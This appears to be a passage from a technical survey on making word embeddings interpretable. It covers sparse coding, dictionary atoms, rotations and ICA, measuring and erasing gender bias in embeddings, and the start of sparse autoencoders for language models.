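The usual penalty on absolute values is the same for these two coordinates, since both add up to 3. It is also the same whether one coordinate is active for every word and another for none, or each is active for half the vocabulary. When Subramanian and colleagues tried this penalty, it gave less coherent coordinates for a given reconstruction error.

They also added random noise to the input vectors during training, which made the resulting vectors another 6% sparser. Even so, with an average activation of 0.15, a word can have about 150 fully active coordinates out of 1,000, three times as many as in the longest NNSE vectors.

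### Scores that depend on the test

For the intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 coordinates at random from each set of vectors and took the majority vote of three paid workers. The table also gives the average accuracy on six classification tasks similar to those of 2015, and 100 times the correlation with people's similarity ratings.

| Input and measure | Dense | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
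|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, intruders found | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec, intruders found | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |
| GloVe, six tasks | 79.0% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| word2vec, six tasks | 81.4% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| GloVe, word similarity | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| word2vec, word similarity | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE's coordinates were far easier to interpret than the others. Its vectors did slightly worse on word similarity and, on average, no worse on classification. *Remote*, for instance, shares one coordinate with *villages* and *huts* and another with *button*, *click* and *keyboard*.

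The comparison gave SPINE an advantage, however. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of coherence known to track human judgements, while the recommended settings for Faruqui's method came from a word-similarity test. They also cut Faruqui's vectors from 3,000 coordinates to 1,000. They credited SPINE's success to its nonlinear transformations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because sparse coding is nonlinear too and both methods rebuild the vector by adding up atoms.

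Faruqui's method scored very differently in a later test. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) applied it to fastText vectors with the full 3,000 coordinates, and people found 77% of the intruders. The questions can't have been much easier than SPINE's, because the dense vectors scored only 31%. The larger dictionary or the different input vectors probably account for most of the difference, so a score for sparse coding is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

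### A dictionary of real words

Templeton's own method uses the vectors of 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives as atoms instead of learning them. These words were chosen to be similar to many other words but not to one another. Each coordinate is therefore labelled with a word. The method represents *heroine* as 0.66 *hero* + 0.35 *protagonist* + 0.14 *actress* + 0.13 *girl*, plus smaller terms, and *carbon* as 0.79 *nitrogen* + 0.30 *fossil* + 0.13 *wood*, plus other terms.

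In early trials, every coordinate mixed grammar and meaning. Templeton therefore added 11 grammatical vectors, such as the average noun and the average offset from singular to plural, and removed these directions from the 3,000 word vectors.

People found 80% of the intruders, or 84% when they also saw the coordinate's name. The 80% is within the margin of error of Faruqui's 77%, so learning the atoms added little or nothing to readability in this test. Learned atoms did give a somewhat smaller reconstruction error than real words for the same number of active coordinates.

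The names only hint at what the coordinates represent. For example, in a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the coordinate named *shall* surprisingly had a large positive weight. Its top words are *henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof* and *hereby*, so it apparently represents a formal tone, which angry reviewers seldom use.

### Breaking an offset into atoms

If two words share a dictionary, their offset is also a sum of atoms:

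x_queen − x_king ≈ Σ_k (a_queen,k − a_king,k) d_k

When one word vector is subtracted from another, atoms that both words use equally cancel out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned 1,000 atoms with non-negative weights from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and named each atom after its top words. *King* and *queen* share a "royal" atom and also a "bedding" atom, because both words are mattress sizes. The "female" atom has a positive weight for *queen*, *she* and *actress*, and a weight of exactly zero for the male words they checked. The weights below are invented to illustrate the subtraction.

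| Atom | *king* | *queen* | *queen* − *king* |
|---|---|---|---|
| royal | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| bedding | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| female | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If *woman* and *man* also differ mainly by 4 units of the female atom, their offset will be almost the same as the first pair's. On this account, an analogy works because both pairs differ in the same few atoms.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by adding an atom to a word's vector, or subtracting it, and looking up the nearest word. They first multiplied each atom by 4 because the atoms have length 1, while the word vectors have an average length of 7.2.

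| Start | Change | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | + 4 × female | *queen* |
| *good* | + 4 × superlative | *best* |
| *Italy* | + 4 × national | *Italian* |
| *hospital* | + 4 × vehicle | *ambulance* |
| *soldier* | − 4 × military | *man* |
| *dancers* | − 4 × profession | *dance* |
| *unwise* | + 4 × negative prefix | *prudent* |

Most of these results fit the atom's name. The last does not, because *unwise* already has a negative prefix, so only subtracting the atom should lead to *prudent*. *Dancers* also loses its plural when it becomes *dance*, although only the profession atom changed.

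The examples are a selection, and the earlier problem with question words also applies here. If the female atom were at right angles to *king*, the sum would still have a cosine of 0.87 with *king*, so *king* itself would probably be the nearest word unless the search excluded it. The word vector closest to the atom is also that of *dowager*, a titled widow, so adding the atom may move *king* towards female nobility rather than towards women in general.

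### How far the atoms explain analogies

Zhang and colleagues also used atoms to answer the Google questions. They first grouped atoms that tend to be active together, because several atoms often have nearly the same meaning. They then ranked candidates by ordinary vector arithmetic, but accepted a word only if the relevant group was more active for it than for the words on the other side of the relation. For *king* to *queen*, the answer had to be more "female" than the male words in the question set. Total accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and from 72.7% to 76.6% for skip-gram, with smaller gains for CBOW and fastText.

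Unlike the plain method, this filter uses information about which group of atoms matters and which words are on each side of the relation. In that respect it resembles the classifier of Drozd and colleagues, which learned the target class from many pairs. The gain is good evidence that atoms can identify an answer's class, but it doesn't show whether the offsets themselves consist of a few atoms.

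The new relations that Zhang and colleagues found with their atoms provide a better test. One atom is active for professions, such as *entertainer*, *poet* and *lawyer*, and almost inactive for *entertain*, *poem* and *law*. Vector arithmetic should do well on these pairs if each differs by about the same amount of this atom and little else, but with GloVe it answered only 36% of the profession questions correctly, compared with 82% for pairs such as *liberal* and *liberalism*. So a relation can have a clear atom even when its offsets vary a great deal, presumably because *poem* and *poet* differ from *entertain* and *entertainer* in many other atoms as well.

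Sparse vectors do badly at analogies, although they should do well if an offset were a swap of shared atoms. Andrews had already found this for GloVe. In Templeton's test, fastText vectors scored 88% on the Google analogy questions, Faruqui's sparse version of them 65%, and the real-word version 50%, although the last two had similar numbers of active coordinates (136 and 127). Rebuilding dense vectors from the real-word version brought the score back to 83%, so the information survives, as it had in Andrews's vectors. Templeton noted that sparse coding can assign very different weights to similar dense vectors.

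*Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) represents relations as rotations of the embedding space, to show that there are compact alternatives to adding a constant offset to a vector.

The atoms are still useful for finding out what an embedding has learned. *King* has a large bedding component in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, but none in vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the word occurs over 30 times as often with royal words as with bedding words. Zhang and colleagues found no meaning for just under 10% of the atoms. They judged this themselves from long lists of top words, without an intrusion test, so the figure is not comparable with SPINE's.

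### Rotating to simpler axes

Rotating word vectors adds no coordinates and leaves every cosine between them unchanged. If the rotated axes can be interpreted, word vectors don't strictly need to be longer or sparse to be interpretable.

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed a technique that psychologists use to make sense of questionnaires. It looks for the rotation in which each word has a few large entries and many small ones. In the simplest version, the software minimises

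Σ_i Σ_{j≠l} a_ij² a_il²

which multiplies the squares of every two entries in a word's vector and adds up the results. For (3, 4) this is 9 × 16 counted twice, or 288. Rotating the vector to (5, 0) reduces it to zero. Other versions add a second term, which applies the same rule to the entries within a coordinate and so favours coordinates on which few words have large values.

Park and colleagues trained 300-coordinate skip-gram and GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and used a formula instead of human judges to measure how much the intruder stands out. They divided the average cosine distance between the intruder and the five top words by the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder doesn't stand out.

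| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Faruqui's method, 3,000 coordinates | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Rotated, word term only | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Rotated, best mixture of terms | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| Rotated, coordinate term only | 1.30 | 1.10 |

The coordinate term by itself gave almost no improvement. Concentrating each word's vector in a few coordinates helped, which is also what a sparsity penalty is meant to do. One rotated coordinate has the top words *twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace* and *internet*, and another has *paintings, portraits, painting, drawings* and *painter*.

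The low score for Faruqui's method conflicts with both human tests, in which it beat the dense vectors. If Park and colleagues measured distances within each set of vectors, the formula may be biased against sparse ones. Words that share few active coordinates have cosines near zero, so the distances between them are all close to 1, and the ratio of those distances is also close to 1.

Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so the rotated vectors kept their accuracy on analogies, with 66.8% on the semantic questions and 65.2% on the grammatical ones. The non-negative version of Faruqui's vectors fell to 56.6% and 48.0%. Word vectors can therefore have readable axes and still keep the offsets that solve analogies, and the drop in accuracy comes from sparse coding rather than from readability.

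A rotated coordinate has a positive and a negative end, and usually only one is easy to interpret. The more coherent one end was, the less coherent the other tended to be. Choosing the end with the larger values raised the best skip-gram ratio from 1.60 to 2.44. Sometimes the words at one end come just before the words at the other in sentences, as with *depends* and *rely* at one end and *on* and *upon* at the other.

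### Why independence finds axes that variance misses

Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people speaking at once. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to word vectors in two steps. The first step finds the principal axes, as SVD does, and rescales them so that the vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction. Rotating the rescaled vectors doesn't change these variances, so the second step uses a different criterion to choose a rotation. It picks the one that makes the values along each axis as unlike a normal distribution as possible.

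The reason is that sums of independent quantities look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves. Suppose two unrelated features, such as being about cars and being Italian, each apply to 10% of words. To give each feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, we assign 3 to the words that have it and −1/3 to the rest. The average fourth power, a common measure of how far a distribution stretches into extreme values, is then 8.1 for each feature. An axis halfway between them has the same variance, but its average fourth power is only 5.6, which is closer to the bell curve's 3. Maximising the average fourth power therefore recovers the two original features, which variance alone could not do.

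In skip-gram vectors with 300 coordinates, ICA found an axis for cars and another for Italian things, and *ferrari* has high values on both. On a distance ratio like Park's, the ICA axes scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax, a rotation from psychology, and 1.13 for the principal axes. The ICA vectors also lost the least accuracy on analogies and word similarity when Yamagiwa and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each vector to zero. ICA therefore makes the vectors nearly sparse without a sparsity penalty. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) confirmed ICA's advantage over principal axes for GloVe vectors.

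Musil and Mareček had tested ICA with human judges in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, using 512-coordinate word2vec vectors. They asked about both ends of every coordinate, and people found 42% of the intruders for ICA and 31% for the original axes. If one end of every coordinate were perfectly clear and people had to guess at the other, they would score 60%. By the same reasoning, 42% corresponds to one clear end for about 54% of the ICA coordinates, and 31% to one for about 27% of the original axes. When GPT-3.5 answered similar questions, it found 467 of 1,024 intruders for ICA, 292 for the original axes and 274 for the principal axes.

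The product of two ICA coordinates is highest for words that have both features. For "sound" and "animals", the top words are *growl, barking* and *purr*. Some coordinates are much narrower, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David, which reflects the news articles in the training text.

### The same axes in other languages and models

If ICA finds real features rather than artifacts of training, separate embeddings should have similar axes. Musil and Mareček ran ICA twice on the same vectors and found that many components from one run matched only one component from the other.

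Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They used translated word pairs to correlate each English axis with each axis of the other language, then paired the axes, starting with the strongest correlations. Matched ICA axes correlated strongly, while most unmatched axes barely correlated. The clearest matches included axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. The principal axes matched much less well under the same procedure. ICA axes also matched between fastText and BERT, and between several image models and English word vectors.

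This matching selects the best of 90,000 correlations, and the plots show only the 100 best-matched axes, so they overstate the agreement. A more informative test finds the word in the other language nearest to an English word and checks whether it is a correct translation. The figures are averages over five languages.

| Method | Original vectors | After random rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|
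| Least-squares mapping | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA axes, matched | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| Principal axes, matched | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The first two methods learn a mapping directly from translated pairs. ICA uses such pairs only to match its axes, and a random choice among 50,000 words would almost never be correct, so 19.5% is strong evidence of shared structure. But it is far below 85%, and Yamagiwa's description of the axes as nearly universal is too strong. ICA equalled the best rotation only after random distortion, which ICA's rescaling largely undoes. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) also objected that the study hadn't first checked how consistent the axes were within each language, and checked this using a statistical clustering method from neuroscience.

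### Coordinates, sparsity, signs or axes

Rotating word vectors makes many of their coordinates readable without adding new ones, so readability doesn't require an overcomplete vector. Extra coordinates still seem to help sparse methods. SPINE's coordinates became more coherent as their number rose from 500 to 2,000, although accuracy on other tasks fell sharply at 2,000. If every word had its own coordinate, the coordinates would be perfectly readable but of little use, because no two words would share one.

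The successful methods all give each word a few large values, whether they use a penalty, a rotation or a search for independent features. The other values don't have to be exactly zero.

Non-negativity works partly in the same way. Li and Hao (2019), in *Sparse Lifting of Dense Vectors*, looked for 1,000 non-negative coordinates that preserve the dot products between dense vectors. Any rotation would preserve the dot products, but the constraint rules out most rotations because they would make some entries negative. It also produces zeros, because two non-negative vectors can be orthogonal only if no coordinate is nonzero in both. Li and Hao then kept an average of 20 entries per word and set them to 1. Rotated axes are readable without the constraint, but mostly at one end, so the benefit of non-negativity is mainly that readers don't have to work out which end.

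The choice of axes therefore matters most, though sparse methods may still do better. Corrected for guessing as above, SPINE's intrusion scores suggest that about 60% to 69% of its coordinates are clear, compared with 54% for ICA. The two tests used different vectors and different judges, so the difference could easily be due to something other than sparsity.

The closest recent comparison uses language models instead of word vectors. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, compared ICA with published sparse autoencoders on three small models. ICA was competitive at detecting a concept with a classifier that used only a few coordinates, and it did better at disrupting one concept by changing a small or moderate number of coordinates. Many of its directions matched those of the autoencoders. Values along the autoencoders' directions are also much further from a bell curve than values along random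 directions, although the autoencoders are not explicitly trained for this.

Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute, rather than as a replacement, because it can't find more directions than the space has coordinates. A 300-coordinate embedding allows at most 300 ICA axes, while Zhang's dictionary has 1,000 atoms for the same space, including separate ones for countries, nationalities and places in China. Extra coordinates are therefore needed more to provide enough features than to make them readable.

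## The gender direction and the attempt to remove it (2016 to 2019)

If the offsets *she* minus *he* and *woman* minus *man* point roughly the same way, their shared direction can serve as an axis for gender. The vector for any other word, such as *nurse*, has a component along this axis, and subtracting that component should leave a vector without gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this on Google's word2vec vectors. They worried, for example, that a search engine using such vectors might rank a computer science student called John above one called Mary whose web page is otherwise identical. Their work became the first large test of whether a direction found through offsets represents the concept it is named after.

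### Ten pairs and one direction

Gender offsets are not exactly parallel, partly because some words have extra senses. *Man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and *grandfather* has a verb sense, used of regulations, that *grandmother* lacks. To reduce the effect of such differences, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs: *she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy* and *female–male*. They scaled each difference vector to length 1 and used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for the most variance among the ten. This first component accounted for more than half of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction, g. Ten random vectors with 300 coordinates would be almost at right angles to each other, so their first component would account for little more than a tenth.

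If all ten differences had the same cosine c with one another, the first component's share would be (1 + 9c)/10, so a share above one half would require a cosine above 0.44. Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.295 for inflections such as plurals in the same vectors. Gender offsets therefore seem unusually consistent, though ten hand-picked pairs are an easier test than the 50 pairs of a BATS relation.

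### Occupations and analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by their position between *she* and *he* to see whether the vectors contain stereotypes. The most extreme on the *she* side were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and on the *he* side *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the positions. The positions were similar in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two embeddings.

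However, most occupations lie only slightly to one side. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 if word vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

They also generated analogies by searching for pairs of words x and y, at most a distance of 1 apart, for which x − y had the highest cosine with *she* − *he*. Of the top 150 pairs, at least five of ten workers rated 29 (19%) as stereotyped, such as *sewing–carpentry* and *nurse–surgeon*, and 72 as appropriate, such as *queen–king*.

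The analogy in the paper's title came from the ordinary additive search, which doesn't allow words in the question as answers. When Nissim and colleagues allowed them, "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to what?" gave *computer programmer*, and the same question about *doctor* gave *doctor*. The formula for generating pairs has no such simple fix, because its answers depend on arbitrary settings. With the 50,000 most frequent words, the counterpart of *doctor* is *doctors* at a distance limit of 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9 and *midwife* at 1.0. With 100,000 words, it is *gynecologist* at all three limits, which may reflect the gender of the patients rather than of the doctors.

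People who expect bias can also see it in a mistaken result. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and others that reported the analogy "*black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*". Manzini's group had accidentally reversed the query, so the embedding had paired *caucasian* with *criminal*. They corrected the error in later versions.

These problems discredit the analogies as evidence, but bias also appears in measures that don't use analogies, as Nissim and colleagues stressed. The Implicit Association Test, for instance, times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted it to word vectors by replacing reaction times with cosines. One of their tests measures how much closer eight male names are to eight career words than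 to eight family words, and compares the result with that for eight female names. They then estimated how often chance would produce an equally large difference by reshuffling the names between the two groups. Vectors trained on web text reproduced a range of known human biases, and the gender associations of occupation words correlated with the share of women in those occupations.

Language models still make such associations. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested four models that had not been trained to follow instructions and measured how a concept changed the odds that the next word would be female rather than male. On average, the odds shifted in the stereotyped direction for 111 of 124 concepts in a direct test and 119 in an indirect one.

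### Subtracting the direction

To remove the gender component from a word vector w, Bolukbasi and colleagues used an ordinary projection:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

They then scaled w′ back to length 1. The table shows the effect on four invented vectors. Rotating the space preserves lengths and angles, so we can put g along the first coordinate, with *she* on the positive side.

| Word | Before | w · g | After subtraction | After rescaling |
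|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| *receptionist* | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| *boss* | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.6 | (0, −0.8, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| *captain* | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | −0.6 | (0, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

Words such as *brother* are gendered by definition and should keep their gender component. The researchers picked 218 of these using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words from the full vocabulary of three million. A further step made the two words in a pair such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* identical except along g, so that *babysit* is equally close to both.

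After these changes, workers rated only 6% of the generated analogies as stereotyped, down from 19%. Accuracy on the Microsoft analogy questions stayed at 57.0%, and scores on two word-similarity tests barely changed.

The drop from 19% to 6% is weak evidence that the stereotypes are gone, because the method practically guarantees such a drop. After the second step, *she* − *he* lies exactly along g, while the difference between two neutral words has no component along g. The cosine between them is therefore zero, so a pair such as *sewing* and *carpentry* can no longer score. The test confirms that the gender direction was removed, but it doesn't measure whether the vectors still encode gender in other ways.

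Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarities between neutral words. *Receptionist*, for instance, was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67% of its similarity to *softball* to the gender direction. After they removed this direction from neutral words, *receptionist* was no longer among the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of the line from *softball* to *football*, but *bookkeeper* was still among them, in fourth place. They had no reference data to measure such indirect effects more generally.

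### What was left

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether words' gender labels could still be recovered after debiasing. They labelled words as male or female by their position between *he* and *she* in the original vectors, leaving out words gendered by definition. They then ran two tests in which random guessing would be right half the time. In the first, a clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two groups without seeing the labels. In the second, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 labelled words predicted the labels of 4,000 others.

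They also tested GloVe vectors from a 2018 study by Zhao and others, who had trained the last coordinate to hold the gender information so that users could drop it. The figures are percentages of words assigned to the right gender. For the 2018 method, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

| Method | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
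|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted (2016) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
| Gender coordinate dropped (2018) | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

A coordinate designed to represent gender thus captured it no more completely than a direction built from offsets. Names and stereotyped words also remained significantly associated after each treatment, as measured by the association tests of Caliskan and colleagues.

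The information survives because words with similar gender associations also resemble each other in other ways. In the invented example, the second coordinate still separates *nurse* and *receptionist* from *boss* and *captain*. Removing the very large gender components of *nurse* and *receptionist* only lowers the cosine between them from 0.87 to 0.80.

For real words the change is usually much smaller. Before rescaling, subtracting each word's component along g changes the dot product of two words by the product of their gender components, which is 0.0064 for two occupations with the average component of 0.08. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it keeps nearly all its neighbours, including *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

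The classifier may be recognising topics rather than gender. The most female words included *petite*, *mums* and *bra*, and the most male ones *rookie*, *burly* and *training camp*, so a classifier could do quite well by separating clothes from sport. Gonen and Goldberg saw this as the danger, because a program that screens job applications can learn to favour words typical of men's CVs without using *he* or *she*. They concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

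### Removing every linear trace

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions to remove:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the gender label from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the directions that the classifier ignores, so that it gives the same output for every word.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

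They applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, the clusters disappeared, and the effects in the three association tests were no longer significant. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the offsets of the ten hand-picked pairs left it at 80.7%. The vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

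Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions, but later work showed that this number depended on their procedure. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection from a single well-chosen projection, which also changed the rest of the space less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. A linear predictor trained with a standard loss, such as logistic regression's, can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's average vector, so if the average vectors are the same, the average scores are too.

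In the invented example, the two female words average (0.6, 0.72, 0.24) and the two male words average (−0.6, −0.72, 0.24). Subtracting g leaves the averages 1.44 apart on the second coordinate. Removing the direction that joins the two averages moves both to (0, 0, 0.24). So removing one direction is enough to make the averages of two classes equal, but that direction has to come from all the labelled words rather than from ten pairs.

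Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W rescales the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction, as in the first step of ICA. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE needs no iterative training. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, it removed 17 directions, while the iterative method removed 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable.

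Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used the erased vectors to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and for men shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158.

### What linear erasure cannot reach

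Two groups of words can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that on one coordinate all the male words are at 0, while half the female words are at 1 and half are at −1. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a classifier that squares the coordinate is always right. In the 2020 experiment, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. Another non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so failure by one classifier does not prove that the information is gone.

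Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. Recent methods have made progress but still lose some useful information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looked for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. On GloVe, this reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%, but the vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, removed the information gradually to track how much useful content disappears with it.

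In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that loss. They trained an autoencoder to produce a code statistically independent of gender, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that code and a separate gender label. With BERT's vectors for biographies, a classifier could then predict gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it also used profession labels. Simai and colleagues' method provably removes all gender information if the code is fully independent of gender and the reconstruction is perfect, but the proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector. They call this assumption idealised, and it does not hold where more women than men are nurses.

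He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that such an association also limits linear erasure. Suppose that 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, and the reverse for men. If no linear classifier can detect gender within either profession, male and female nurses have the same average vector, n, and male and female surgeons have the same average, s. The average for all women is then 0.9n + 0.1s, and the average for all men is 0.1n + 0.9s. The two averages differ by 0.8(n − s), so they are equal only if n = s, in which case no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons either. One can therefore hide gender from linear classifiers across the whole dataset or within each profession, but doing both also hides profession from them.

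LEACE hides gender across the whole dataset, but the gap between women and men is measured within each profession. This may be why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier. In four image models, He and colleagues confirmed that attributes of faces remained readable within groups after LEACE. Their variant equalises the averages within each group instead, so it leaves in place whatever the group itself reveals. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extended LEACE to protect the information needed for a task, but it still erases across the whole dataset, so the same conflict between erasing across the dataset and erasing within groups applies.

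## Sparse dictionaries in language models (2021 to 2026)

In a word embedding, *left* has the same vector in "she left early" and "her left hand". A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence. BERT, for example, passes every token through 12 layers, and each layer adjusts the token's vector to fit the surrounding text. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 240 vectors.

This gives a dictionary far more to learn from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a dictionary of 3,000 atoms has about 33 examples per atom, whereas a language model can supply billions of vectors. Researchers can also run a test that a table of word vectors doesn't allow. The later layers of the network use each vector to compute the output, so changing a vector can change what the model writes. If atom d has weight a in the vector x, replacing x with

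x + (a′ − a) d

changes the weight to a′ and leaves the rest of the vector alone, including any part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues applied the word-vector method to BERT with few changes. Chen and his co-author Olshausen had worked with Zhang on the GloVe atoms of 2019, and the paper also cites Faruqui and Arora as predecessors. Each layer of BERT adds its changes to the vector it receives, so information from early layers should still be present in later ones. The researchers therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers. Their objective was essentially that of NNSE, but they gave frequent words less influence on the atoms.

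One atom shows how BERT separates the senses of *left*. At the bottom of the network, the vectors with the largest weights on this atom come from several senses, but by layer 4 they all come from the verb meaning "depart". A classifier that used only this weight to decide whether *left* was a verb had an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. The dictionary was learned without labelled sentences, although the classifier needed them. Arora and colleagues had to look for the senses of *tie* in a single vector, whereas BERT does much of that separation itself and the dictionary helps to show in which layers it happens.

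Other atoms respond to patterns that span several words. One responds to converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 examples at layers 4 and 6 fit this description, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

To check their interpretations, Yun and colleagues rewrote sentences and measured the weights again. The atom they named "consecutive adjectives" had a weight of 9.5 in a review that called an album exhilarating, ecstatic and thrilling. Replacing these with other enthusiastic adjectives gave 9.2, negative ones 8.2 and neutral ones 6.2, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. The atom therefore seems to respond to emotional tone as well as grammar, though its name mentions only grammar. These edits test what activates an atom, but not how BERT uses it. The researchers also named the patterns by hand after reading the top examples, a practice that had produced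 misleading interpretations of BERT's neurons.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason to expect a network to represent more features than it has coordinates. The paper describes very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer coordinates and then rebuild the list. When features were often active, the networks kept about one feature per coordinate and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap.

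For instance, five features in two coordinates can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.81. In a simplified version of the network, we can read each feature by taking the dot product with its direction, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. If one feature is active with strength 1, the result is 0.69 for that feature and 0 for the other four.

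This can fail when two features are active at once. If they are not neighbours, each scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both disappear, and the feature between them wrongly reads 0.31. But two or more features coincide on only about 0.1% of inputs if each is independently active 1% of the time, compared with 81% if each is active half the time, so overlap causes few errors only when features are rarely active.

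If large models store features in this way, each of their vectors is a sum of a few directions from a long list, which is the form sparse coding assumes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding, applied to network activations. It also notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

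### From 4,096 atoms to 34 million

In 2023, two groups applied sparse autoencoders, which compute all the atoms' weights in one pass, to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used small models from the Pythia family. The researchers had a language model describe each atom and tested how well the description predicted the atom's activity. The atoms scored higher than neurons, principal components or ICA directions. By changing the atoms' weights, the researchers could also locate more precisely than with earlier decompositions what determined the model's choice of a name in a sentence.

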